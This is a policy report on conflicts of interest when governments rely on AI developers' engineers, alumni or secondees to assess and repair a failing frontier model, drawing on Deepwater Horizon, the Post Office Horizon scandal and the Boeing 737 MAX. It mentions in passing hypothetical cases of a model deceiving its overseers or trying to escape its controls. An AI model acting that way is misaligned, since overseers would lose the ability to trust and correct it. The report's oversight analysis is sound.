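# Conflicts of interest when governments rely on AI developers' experts in a crisis

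## Who the experts are and what counts as a conflict of interest

A government facing a dangerous failure of an advanced AI system needs people who can explain what went wrong, estimate how bad it may get and judge whether a proposed repair will work. For the most capable general-purpose models, many of the people with this expertise work for the company that trained the model, used to work there, or own its shares. Companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. The responsible developer is the one whose model has failed.

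Ties like these create a conflict of interest, which means that a private interest or tie could improperly influence a person's official judgement, whether or not it does. Under the standard government remedies, an official may have to sell shares, obtain a waiver (written permission to take part despite a financial conflict), or recuse themselves, which means staying out of the matter altogether. Recusal works well when a colleague can take over. In an AI emergency there may be no such colleague, because people with no stake in the developer have often never examined its model's internals.

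### Why the developer knows its model best

A frontier model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training to make the model's output useful. Developers usually keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so outsiders can do little more than send such a model text and read its replies. An engineer who has the weights can trace the internal activity that preceded a harmful output, retrain a copy to see whether the fault disappears, or run the model without the public version's filters. Outsiders can do the same when a company publishes its weights. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, in 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, assessed a model with published weights, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

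Weights alone rarely explain why a model misbehaves. An investigator also wants the training data, a record of which behaviour the developer rewarded, and earlier versions of the model, which may show when the fault first appeared. Logs show what the model did, for whom and with which tools. The developer's internal software matters too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its "scaffolding", the software that lets it plan and act, so testers have to experiment before they know what a model can do. Engineers also know things that aren't written down, such as which alarms are usually false or which repairs the team has already tried and abandoned.

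Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) concluded in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that the deepest technical knowledge of how models work and where they are vulnerable is held mainly by the companies that develop them. IFP adds that competition keeps much of this knowledge secret, and that briefings to policymakers tend to be infrequent and sanitised. In the United States, developers choose whether to submit models for government testing before release, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. IFP found that weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model in 2026, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to it.

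Egan and colleagues note that governments also know things about nuclear, biological and cyber threats that companies don't, and that the US National Nuclear Security Administration has helped Anthropic assess nuclear risks since early 2024. A developer may be the only one able to explain why its model produced a dangerous recipe, but a government laboratory can better judge whether the recipe would work.

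### How many people governments have

CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By the end of September 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many people still call it CAISI. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP puts its funds closer to $15 million a year because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which it spreads over two years.

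Egan and colleagues estimate that a federal AI specialist costs about $342,000 a year with benefits and overheads. At that price, $10 million would pay for 29 people and $15 million for about 44, with nothing left for computing. Some staff may cost less or nothing. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, was roughly the fifth person to join the institute, in April 2024, and Stanford lent him free of charge, as he recounted in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). Still, the workforce is probably a few dozen people. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists six teams, which would give each of them five to seven people. Responding to an incident day and night takes three shifts, so a single team could keep about two people at work at any hour. At the end of September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring.

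Other teams could help, and CAISI could pause its routine testing for a week. But its chemistry and biology specialists would have less to offer if the failing model had broken into computer networks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more staff than CAISI, reporting more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which includes the loan, gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But UK AISI also covers a wide field, from cyber misuse to the effect of AI on people's opinions. If 100 specialists were split evenly among the seven research areas it gives as examples, each area would have about 14.

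The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count. That figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and only one of the office's original five units dealt with AI safety. The office could therefore assign far fewer people to the technical analysis of a failing model.

Turnover further reduces American capacity. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in February 2025 that she was leaving, and soon afterwards reported mass dismissals of probationary staff put most of her former colleagues at risk (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had been director for four days in April 2026 when the White House removed him. His successor, Chris Fall, left after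 three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, MeriTalk reported. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Britain's institute also has an interim director, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

Proposals to enlarge CAISI differ widely. A bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year but cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, Roll Call reported. Egan and colleagues propose spending $59.2 million and employing 100 people. IFP estimates that the full list of tasks would cost $84 million. Even with the largest of these budgets, the developers would still hold the weights and logs, so the government would need less outside help in an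 emergency but would still need some.

### Five kinds of expert

A surge expert is a specialist whom a government brings in for a short time because its permanent staff are too few or lack the knowledge. Surge experts come from different places, and some people who advise in a crisis never join the government.

A secondee works for the government while a company still employs her or has granted her leave. If she comes from the responsible developer, her knowledge is current, and she may know the failing model, its monitoring tools and which colleague to call about a particular log. She also has a job to go back to. Reich was seconded from Stanford in the same way, but the university had no frontier model to protect.

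Alumni have fully left the developer. Governments already depend on them in permanent posts. Paul Christiano, who leads AI safety work at CAISI, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, ran OpenAI's governance team. Alumni no longer answer to the company but may still own part of it. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left eight months before an incident may never have worked on the model that failed, though they will probably understand how the company builds and tests its models.

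The responsible developer's representatives know the most and can act at once, for instance by retrieving records or shutting the model down. But they speak for the company, so officials who ask them what the logs contain are questioning an interested party, as a court does when it hears a litigant. The conflict of interest becomes a problem if officials also let them decide whether the model is safe to switch back on.

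Employees of a rival developer understand large-scale training and may have seen a similar fault in their own models. But they do not know the history of the affected model, and their employer stands to gain if customers leave the company that built it.

Outside evaluators work at universities, non-profit testing organisations and specialist firms. They are the obvious choice for a government that wants independent experts, though some are more independent than others. CAISI has invited outsiders to work with it through federal hiring and guest-researcher arrangements, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. An evaluator who has tested the responsible developer's models before usually did so with the developer's permission, and may need that permission again. An evaluator who has never had access doesn't have that tie to the developer, but also lacks experience with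 its models.

### What makes an interest a conflict

The most widely used account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher, argued in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) that a conflict exists under conditions where a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a doctor the primary interest is the patient's health, and for an official investigating an AI failure it is an accurate finding and public safety. Secondary interests include money, advancement and the wish to help friends. Thompson stressed that there is usually nothing wrong with a secondary interest in itself, but that it becomes a problem when it carries too much weight in a professional decision.

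Michael Davis, who writes on professional ethics, defined conflicts of interest in *Conflict of Interest in the Professions* (2001). By his definition, a person has a conflict if someone relies on her to exercise judgement on their behalf and she has a special interest that tends to interfere with doing it properly. Judgement is central to this definition and means making decisions that no routine can settle. An engineer exercises very little judgement when she copies a log file under instruction, but a great deal when she decides whether a line in that log shows deception or a harmless bug, and nobody else on the team may be able to check her decision.

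Both accounts define a conflict of interest as a situation, so neither requires proof that the person has acted wrongly. Thompson avoids judging motives because outsiders can seldom discover them, and sometimes the person does not know them herself. He instead asks how likely undue influence is, given the size of the interest and the person's freedom to decide, and how serious the harm would be, given what is at stake and how closely others review the decision. A surge expert in an AI emergency can have a large interest in a high-stakes decision, wide freedom to make it, and little review by others.

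Bias is skewed judgement, whatever the cause. A researcher with no money at stake may habitually underrate a certain danger. If colleagues know the direction and rough size of the bias, they can allow for it, as with a scale that always reads two kilograms heavy. Davis argued that a conflict of interest is harder to allow for because nobody knows how much it has affected the expert's judgement, or whether it has at all. An expert can have a serious conflict and still give entirely honest advice. Corruption goes further than either bias or a conflict of interest, since it involves an actual abuse of office for private gain.

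Disagreeing with other experts or holding an opinion about AI is not in itself a conflict of interest. Two evaluators with no stake in the developer may read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was trying to escape its controls. One scientist may have warned publicly about AI for years, while another thinks the warnings are exaggerated. Treating either opinion as a conflict of interest would disqualify nearly everyone who has thought about the question.

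Scholars disagree about how far the definition should extend. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that beliefs and personal experience are unavoidable, and that treating them as conflicts makes the rules less clear and excludes useful perspectives. Thompson thought rules could deal with money more easily than with other motives because it is measurable, though he did not think it was a worse motive. Davis's definition is wider and includes loyalties and emotions if they tend to make judgement less reliable. For AI incidents, the wider definition seems the better guide to where advice may go wrong, even if the law can police only part of what it covers.

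### The engineer

A hypothetical case shows how these ties combine. An engineer has $2 million of vested shares in a developer, X, meaning she already owns them. Officials ask her to join the government team analysing X's failing model. In version A, she is on leave from X, would serve as a secondee, and holds $600,000 of unvested restricted stock units (RSUs), which are shares X has promised to deliver over time if she stays employed there. In version B, she left X eight months ago and holds no unvested stock.

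| Interest or tie | Version A: on leave from X | Version B: left eight months ago |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | $2 million | $2 million |
| Unvested stock | $600,000, if she stays employed | None |
| Career | Expects to return to X | May want work at X or elsewhere in the industry |
| Loyalty | Current colleagues and managers | Former colleagues, some still friends |
| Reputation | May have to judge her own recent work | May have to judge methods she helped design |
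| Secrecy | Owes X confidentiality as an employee | May still owe it under her old contract |

If the team's findings became public and X lost a tenth of its value, the engineer would lose $260,000 in version A and $200,000 in version B. Either loss is more than a year's government pay, which IFP puts at $195,200 for a typical technical specialist at CAISI.

Ethics officials commonly distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts, and the engineer could have any of them. On the Thursday before the call, she owns the shares but has no official judgement to make about X, so her conflict is potential. It becomes actual once she joins the team and has to help decide whether the model can stay online. If she had sold every share a month earlier and had no other tie to X, but a newspaper still listed her as a shareholder, her conflict would be only apparent. People who reasonably believed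 the newspaper would still have grounds to doubt the team's findings.

Two of her difficulties fit the definitions less neatly. The first is her duty of confidentiality to X, which may entitle the company to her silence when the government needs her to speak freely. These obligations conflict even if she has nothing to gain either way. The second is the habits of thought she learned at X. She may assume that the company's safety tests measure the right things because everyone around her did for years, and selling her shares would not change that. When an official adopts an industry's assumptions without bribery or any hope of gain, it is called cognitive capture.

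## What happened when governments relied on the responsible company's experts before AI

In other industries, governments relied on the responsible company's experts long before AI. Three cases are unusually well documented because courts, prosecutors and public inquiries later obtained the companies' internal documents. They are the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the British Post Office's prosecutions based on Fujitsu's Horizon software, and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner.

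### Deepwater Horizon: how much oil was escaping

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers, and oil began to escape from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated offshore drilling. *Stopping the Spill*, a staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that MMS had at most five employees in Houston to oversee BP's work on the well. One of them thought the industry had ten times the agency's expertise. When senior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over the operation, both said they would hire a major oil company.

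Officials also struggled to find out how fast the oil was escaping. Their public estimate rose five times between April and August, as the same commission's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil* recounts.

| Date in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels a day) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently BP, without supporting documents |
| 28 April | 5,000 | A government scientist's rough estimate from the visible flow |
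| 27 May | 12,000–25,000 | Minimum figures from the Flow Rate Technical Group |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | Pooled estimates from six of the group's experts |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | The group's work plus pressure readings at the well |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings from the cap that sealed the well |

The US District Court (2015) in New Orleans later put the total at 4.0 million barrels, below the government's figure of 4.9 million. That is still about 46,500 barrels a day, roughly nine times the figure officials gave the public for most of May.

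The figure of 5,000 came not from BP but from a one-page note by a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, who called it very rough, left out a second leak, and mainly wanted to warn colleagues that 1,000 was far too low. But BP kept defending the figure while it had much higher estimates of its own. According to the US Department of Justice, BP admitted that David Rainey, a BP executive, manipulated internal estimates to understate the flow, while its engineering teams were getting much higher results with better methods. Some of those engineers put the flow at between 64,000 and 146,000 barrels a day, Courthouse News reported. BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress. Rainey denied fitting his estimates to the official number. The judge at his trial threw out the obstruction charge, as Energy Voice reported, and the jury acquitted him of lying to investigators.

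So BP's engineers probably judged the severity of the spill better than the government did at first, but the company distorted what it passed on. BP had a strong reason to prefer a low estimate, because the maximum fine rose with every barrel spilled. At trial it argued that 2.45 million barrels had reached the sea, while the government argued for 4.19 million. At $4,300 a barrel, the top rate for gross negligence, that difference changed the maximum fine by about $7.5 billion. The judge settled on 3.19 million barrels.

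Outsiders exposed the error after obtaining some data. On 12 May BP released a thirty-second video of oil leaving the broken pipe, and within a day three scientists had produced far higher estimates. Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, used software that tracks the billows in a plume from frame to frame. His result implied about 36,000 barrels of oil a day from that leak alone, and about 50,000 from both leaks after BP released footage of the second. BP responded to the first estimates by saying that nobody could measure the flow accurately. But on 1 May it had asked the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to examine the wellhead and measure the flow, then cancelled the work, saying it needed to concentrate on containing the oil. The Woods Hole team took sonar and acoustic readings on 31 May, which indicated a flow of 59,200 barrels a day.

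None of these scientists needed to have worked on the well. They needed footage and access, which BP controlled.

Using independent experts did not guarantee a good estimate either. The government set up its Flow Rate Technical Group on 19 May with federal and university scientists, including Wereley. The group first published only its members' minimum estimates. It left out the maximums, several above 50,000 barrels a day, because the members thought they could not calculate a reliable upper limit from the video. The first official range to include 60,000 relied on a pressure gauge that Energy Secretary Steven Chu's scientists had asked BP to install. Commission staff later reported that this gauge had probably malfunctioned, so the estimate may have been right partly by luck.

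### Deepwater Horizon: closing the well

Nobody could replace BP for the repair itself. It had the ships, the engineers and an effectively unlimited budget. When one team could not get priority at a machine shop, BP bought the shop. BP designed and built the capping stack, a set of valves that finally sealed the well on 15 July, and its crews rehearsed the installation on land.

Government scientists improved the work. Staff from the national laboratories helped check that the damaged equipment on the seabed could bear the stack's weight. The government also pressed BP to fit two pressure sensors accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch (psi), because the only existing sensor could be wrong by 400 psi. A later scientific paper, summarised in Bailey's *The science behind Macondo well capping*, gave part of the credit to shared offices and excellent access to BP's data. That access took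 weeks to establish. BP at first answered specific requests but volunteered little, so officials had to know what to ask for. On the night of 28 May, an MMS official and a Coast Guard admiral walked into a closed BP meeting, surprising the participants, and said they had a right to be there.

BP was less reliable when it predicted whether its repairs would work. It told the Interior Department that a large steel dome had a "Medium/High" chance of capturing the oil, although its engineers gave the dome an even chance at best. Icy crystals of methane and water clogged it, as other industry experts had expected. BP's chief executive then gave the "top kill", an attempt to force the oil back down with heavy mud, a 60 to 70 per cent chance of success. BP's head of engineering later told Commission staff that the planned pumping rates were unlikely to work against a flow above 15,000 barrels a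 day. The flow was probably at least three times that.

It is less clear that BP's false figures delayed the repair. The other parties to the lawsuit argued that officials would have skipped the top kill if they had known the true flow rate. The US District Court rejected this, partly because government scientists had never trusted the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day. The judge also accepted that pumping debris into the well to narrow the opening could have let the top kill work against a stronger flow.

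After the top kill failed, BP's favoured explanation was that mud had escaped through ruptured disks in the well's casing. If so, sealing the well might force oil sideways into the rock and up through the seabed, where it would be nearly impossible to contain. Officials and BP therefore put off sealing the well and concentrated on collecting the oil. Government scientists doubted the explanation but could not rule it out, and several later concluded that the top kill had failed because the flow was too strong. The judge found no dishonesty in BP's analysis.

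BP was right to want the well kept shut, the most dangerous decision of the operation, and the government's science advisers were wrong to oppose it. When the capping stack closed on 15 July, engineers expected the pressure to reach at least 7,500 psi if the well was sound, but it rose to just over 6,600. After an hour and a half of discussion, the advisers agreed that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral, pointed out that the two sides had already agreed to keep testing for 24 hours if the pressure was in this range. Overnight, Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist in California, modeled the reservoir using a phone photograph of the pressure curve. He found that the reservoir was more depleted than anyone had assumed, which explained the low pressure without a leak, and the well stayed shut.

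BP had an interest in keeping the well closed, and its view was also correct. If officials had dismissed that view because of BP's interest, they might have reopened a sound well. Instead, the agreed rule gave them a night to check, and Hsieh could check because he had the readings.

### The former BP scientist who stayed out

Steven Koonin, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, had been BP's chief scientist from 2004 to 2009. He recused himself from everything to do with the spill. The Washington Times (2010) reported that BP had paid him $1.8 million for 2008 and the first three months of 2009, and that his disclosure form listed BP stock worth more than $1 million. He had planned to forfeit his unvested BP shares before joining the government. His position was similar to the engineer's in version B.

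The department said it had not missed Koonin, since it had more than 200 scientists, engineers and other experts working on the spill. Lawrence Cathles, a Cornell earth scientist, was not sure Koonin should be barred. "Who but someone from the industry really knows what's going on?" he asked. He suggested that Koonin could declare his history and let colleagues take it into account.

Koonin had worked mainly on long-range strategy and alternative energy at BP, so his absence probably made little difference to the engineers. He might have been more useful in May, when officials did not know which data to request from BP or whom to ask. The records do not show how much his absence mattered, because nobody can compare the response with one that included him.

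Koonin's recusal did not remove every tie to BP, because Chu still led the government's scientific team. Before entering government, Chu had run a laboratory that received a BP research grant, and Koonin, whom Chu jokingly called his twin brother, had chosen the laboratory to receive the grant, according to a press article that Oil Watchdog (2010) reposted.

### Post Office Horizon: the engineer as witness

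Fujitsu supplied Britain's state-owned Post Office with an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office usually blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them itself. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. Fujitsu held the error records and employed the people who could interpret them.

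One of those people was Gareth Jenkins, an engineer who had helped build Horizon. According to evidence heard by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office brought him into the case of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster accused of theft, because it needed someone at Fujitsu to answer the defence expert's report. Jenkins testified in support of Horizon at her trial in October 2010. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. About two weeks before he testified, Jenkins had written an internal note about a fault that disturbed some branches' accounts. The fault affected a newer version of Horizon than the one in dispute, and the jury did not hear about it.

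In 2019, after 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others in 2021, ruling that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, wrote in the first volume of its report in 2025 that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees had known that a later version of Horizon could show gains and losses that did not exist.

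The truth took far longer to emerge than it did after Deepwater. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Jenkins had failed to mention faults he knew about and had breached his duty to the court as an expert. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but the people convicted on his evidence did not learn of the advice for years.

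Jenkins told the inquiry that he had acted honestly and did not remember a 2005 solicitors' letter about the duties of an expert witness. Post Office Scandal's *Gareth Jenkins Day 2*, a journalist's account of his evidence, reports that he saw himself as part of the prosecution team and that the Post Office never formally briefed him on those duties. His lawyers, in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Closing Submissions on Behalf of Gareth Jenkins* (2024), placed his role within a wider pattern of prosecution failures. The inquiry has not yet published its conclusions about him, and its remaining volumes were still unfinished in July (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

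Jenkins worked for Fujitsu, but the Post Office also had a conflict of interest. It was the alleged victim, the prosecutor and Fujitsu's customer, and it relied on Horizon to run its business. The inquiry found that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). A prosecutor with no stake in the software would have had more reason to ask Fujitsu for its list of known faults. In the Deepwater spill, by contrast, the government wanted to know how much oil was really flowing, and it had scientists who could challenge BP.

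### Boeing 737 MAX: certification by the manufacturer's employees

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe. It has long delegated much of the detailed work to the manufacturer's engineers, who check designs on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. Like the engineer in version A, they owe a duty to the government and have a career at the company they are examining.

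The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot action. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed conditions. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and gave it much more power over the tail, while letting it act on a single sensor's reading.

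The House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX gives the fullest account of what the FAA was told. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA that result, though some of the employees who acted for the agency knew about it.

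Some of the deception did not involve delegation. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots would need. Those officials believed that MCAS worked only at high speed, and they removed it from their report on training. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

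The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly, partly because Boeing had spread the relevant information across separate documents. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the delegated engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

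Two crashes exposed the error. In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. Boeing's specialists also helped the crash investigators, as manufacturers do under the American "party system".

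Boeing wrote the revised MCAS software, which compares two sensors, acts only once each time it is triggered, and cannot overpower the pilots. But in June 2019, FAA pilots testing the revised aircraft in a simulator found a separate computer fault that could also force the nose down, and Boeing had to make further changes. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, twenty months after grounding it.

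### Repair and judgement

These cases suggest that the company's engineers should do the repair and somebody else should judge how serious the failure is and who is at fault. The evidence is stronger for the second part. BP defended a figure far below its own engineers' estimates, an engineer who had helped build Horizon vouched for it in court, and Boeing kept from the FAA a test result that pointed to danger. In each case, a candid answer would have cost the company money, delayed its work or damaged its reputation.

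Governments need to take more care when relying on a company's experts for repairs, because every repair includes judgements about whether it will work. BP was indispensable for building the cap, but it was too hopeful about the dome and the top kill. Boeing had to rewrite its software, but FAA pilots found a fault it still needed to fix. BBC News' *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry* reports that Jenkins said Fujitsu fixed Horizon bugs quickly. Fraser, however, found that one bug had affected branches for years.

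A better dividing line is whether others can check the company's answer. Everyone could see on camera whether oil was still leaving the well, and BP wanted it to stop as much as the government did. A subpostmaster had no way to see whether a software fault had created her shortfall. AI repairs may be closer to the subpostmaster's case. Developers can retrain a model until it no longer gives a harmful answer in their tests, but this may not remove the cause, and the failure may return in a situation nobody tested. Officials would need the developer's engineers to make the repair and people outside the company, with full access to the model and its logs, to test it.

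Three cases cannot show how often company experts mislead governments. All three became famous because something went badly wrong, and frank advice in a crisis that ends well rarely leads to a public inquiry. A fairer sample would include apparent successes such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Much of the evidence also comes from lawsuits and prosecutions, in which lawyers look for misconduct.

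The cases also differ in ways that matter for an AI emergency. Only Deepwater was a fast-moving crisis in which the government had to work beside the company. The damage at the Post Office built up over years of prosecutions, and the FAA made its main mistakes before the aircraft had carried any passengers. Nearly all the experts were still on the company's payroll. The one prominent former employee, Koonin, took no part, so these cases offer almost no evidence about how someone like the engineer in version B would behave.

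## Hiring industry experts in an emergency under US law

In the United States, the ethics rules that apply to an expert on an emergency team depend largely on how she joins it. Officials could appoint her to a federal job, borrow her from another employer, hire her through a contractor, or phone her for advice. These routes take anywhere from minutes to months, and under the loosest arrangement she has almost no formal ethical duties.

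The main criminal ethics laws are in title 18 of the US Code. Under section 208, a government employee may not take part in a matter that affects her own finances or her outside employer's. Section 209 forbids anyone but the government to pay her for her government work. Sections 203 and 205 restrict her from acting for others in their dealings with the government, and section 207 limits what she may do for a private employer after she leaves government. A separate impartiality regulation can require her to step aside from a matter involving a company she left within the past year, as in version B.

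### Ordinary and emergency appointments

Competitive federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI. Agencies can shorten this with direct-hire authority, which lets them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, has granted this authority for certain AI jobs, as Hinton (2025) reminded agencies in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*. But the hiring agency must still advertise the post, so direct hire is more likely to take weeks than days.

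A quicker route is Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring. One exception, for critical needs, lets an agency appoint someone for 30 days and extend the appointment by another 30, which gives the agency time to arrange something longer. Of all the formal appointments, this one best suits a request at short notice. A different Schedule A authority, created for AI in December 2023, would not help because it covers staff who support AI projects and excludes technical AI posts, as Government Executive (2024) reported.

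Security clearances can take longer than hiring. LawAI says they usually take two to six months or more, although agencies have sometimes cleared urgent political appointees in weeks or days. Agencies can also grant an interim clearance while the full check continues. Without a clearance, the engineer might be able to examine the model's logs but not intelligence about a foreign group exploiting the fault.

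An ordinary employee must follow all the ethics laws. In version A, X would have to stop paying the engineer's salary, and section 208 would apply in both versions because of her shares.

### Special government employees

In 1962 Congress created a looser category, the special government employee, for people who advise the government occasionally or for a short time. They may be paid or unpaid, and the agency must expect them to serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The engineer could qualify through a 30-day emergency appointment, or as an expert or consultant hired by the day. If she worked seven days a week, she would reach 130 days after about four months. Elon Musk held this status for about four months in 2025 while still running Tesla and SpaceX.

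Section 209 does not apply to special government employees, so X could keep paying the engineer while she worked for the government. Companies have done this before. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt of Standardized Restricted Stock Units* (2026) mentions a 1980s executive exchange programme in which companies nominated employees and paid them during a year of otherwise unpaid government service. The limits on acting for others are also narrower for special government employees. For the first 60 days of her service, the engineer could not represent X in matters she had worked on as an official. After that, the ban would also cover other matters involving specific parties that were pending at her agency.

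Section 208 still applies in full, so the status would solve the problem of her salary but not that of her $2 million in shares.

### Borrowing people from other employers

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some non-profit organisations. The agency and the lender agree how to divide the salary, and the main ethics laws apply to borrowed staff as they do to federal employees. The act allows arrangements such as Stanford's loan of Rob Reich to the AI Safety Institute.

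The act excludes ordinary companies, so X could not lend the engineer in version A. In version B, a university could lend her if she had joined it after leaving X and worked there for at least 90 days. She might then arrive as an academic with no visible link to industry, while still owning $2 million of X's shares.

Some agencies have exchange programmes that accept company staff. Under Defense Department rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a visiting employee may continue to receive pay and benefits from her company. The main ethics laws cover her, and she may not see trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to that company. Assignments last at least three months. CAISI could not use this programme directly because it is part of the Commerce Department. Exchanges also tend to serve less urgent projects. For example, the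 Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* describes a Disney executive who helped the border agency improve airport queues for passengers.

### Contractors, committees and volunteers

An agency can also pay a firm to supply an expert. Competition for a government contract often takes months, but procurement rules let agencies limit competition when delay would seriously harm the government. An existing contract is faster still, because the agency can add a task to it and the firm can hire the engineer to do it.

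Section 208 does not bind contractors' staff, because they are not government employees. Procurement rules deal with conflicts that affect the firm, and the agency can write conflict-of-interest terms into the contract, but how strictly an individual expert is covered depends largely on what the agency negotiates. As a contractor, the engineer would be free of section 208 but have less authority. She could analyse the model and recommend keeping it offline, but an official would have to decide. Agencies also generally may not supervise contractors' staff as if they were employees, which would be awkward for a team working closely together in an emergency.

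Advisory committees are usually too slow for an emergency. To create one under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an agency must consult another agency, publish a notice and file a charter. Each meeting must then normally be announced 15 days ahead, though an existing committee could meet with less notice in exceptional circumstances. Members who give their own judgement usually serve as special government employees, but the ethics laws for employees do not cover "representatives", who openly speak for an industry.

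The act applies to groups that give collective advice. Officials can therefore phone five of X's engineers separately without creating a committee, and answering questions does not make any of the engineers a government employee.

Volunteers can start within hours, but only in some emergencies. Under 31 U.S.C. 1342, federal officials may not accept voluntary services except in "emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property". The ban stops agencies from taking on work that Congress has not funded and may later feel obliged to pay for. In 1990 Congress clarified that the exception does not cover regular government work whose suspension would pose no imminent threat. An AI system helping attackers shut down hospital computers would probably qualify as an emergency, but CAISI's routine testing would not. Outside an emergency, an agency can often accept unpaid help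 if the person waives any claim to pay in writing beforehand and no law fixes a salary for the job.

The emergency exception does not settle which ethics laws a volunteer must follow. Section 208 can apply to unpaid people if they are really working as officials. In 1977, Justice Department lawyers concluded that giving general advice did not make an unpaid presidential adviser an employee, but that he needed an appointment once he began coordinating official work on a particular issue. By the same reasoning, the engineer could explain a log file over the phone without becoming an employee, but she probably should have an appointment if she spent the weekend directing CAISI's tests.

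### Comparing the routes

| Route | Likely start | Who pays the expert | Ethics laws | The engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Minutes | Nobody, or her usual employer | Those for employees do not apply | Possible in both versions |
| Emergency volunteer | Hours | Nobody, or X in version A | Uncertain; depends on the work she does | Possible in both versions if life or property is at risk |
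| Contract | Days, if a contract already exists | The contractor | Sections 208 and 209 do not apply; contract terms do | Possible in both versions; X would have to agree in version A |
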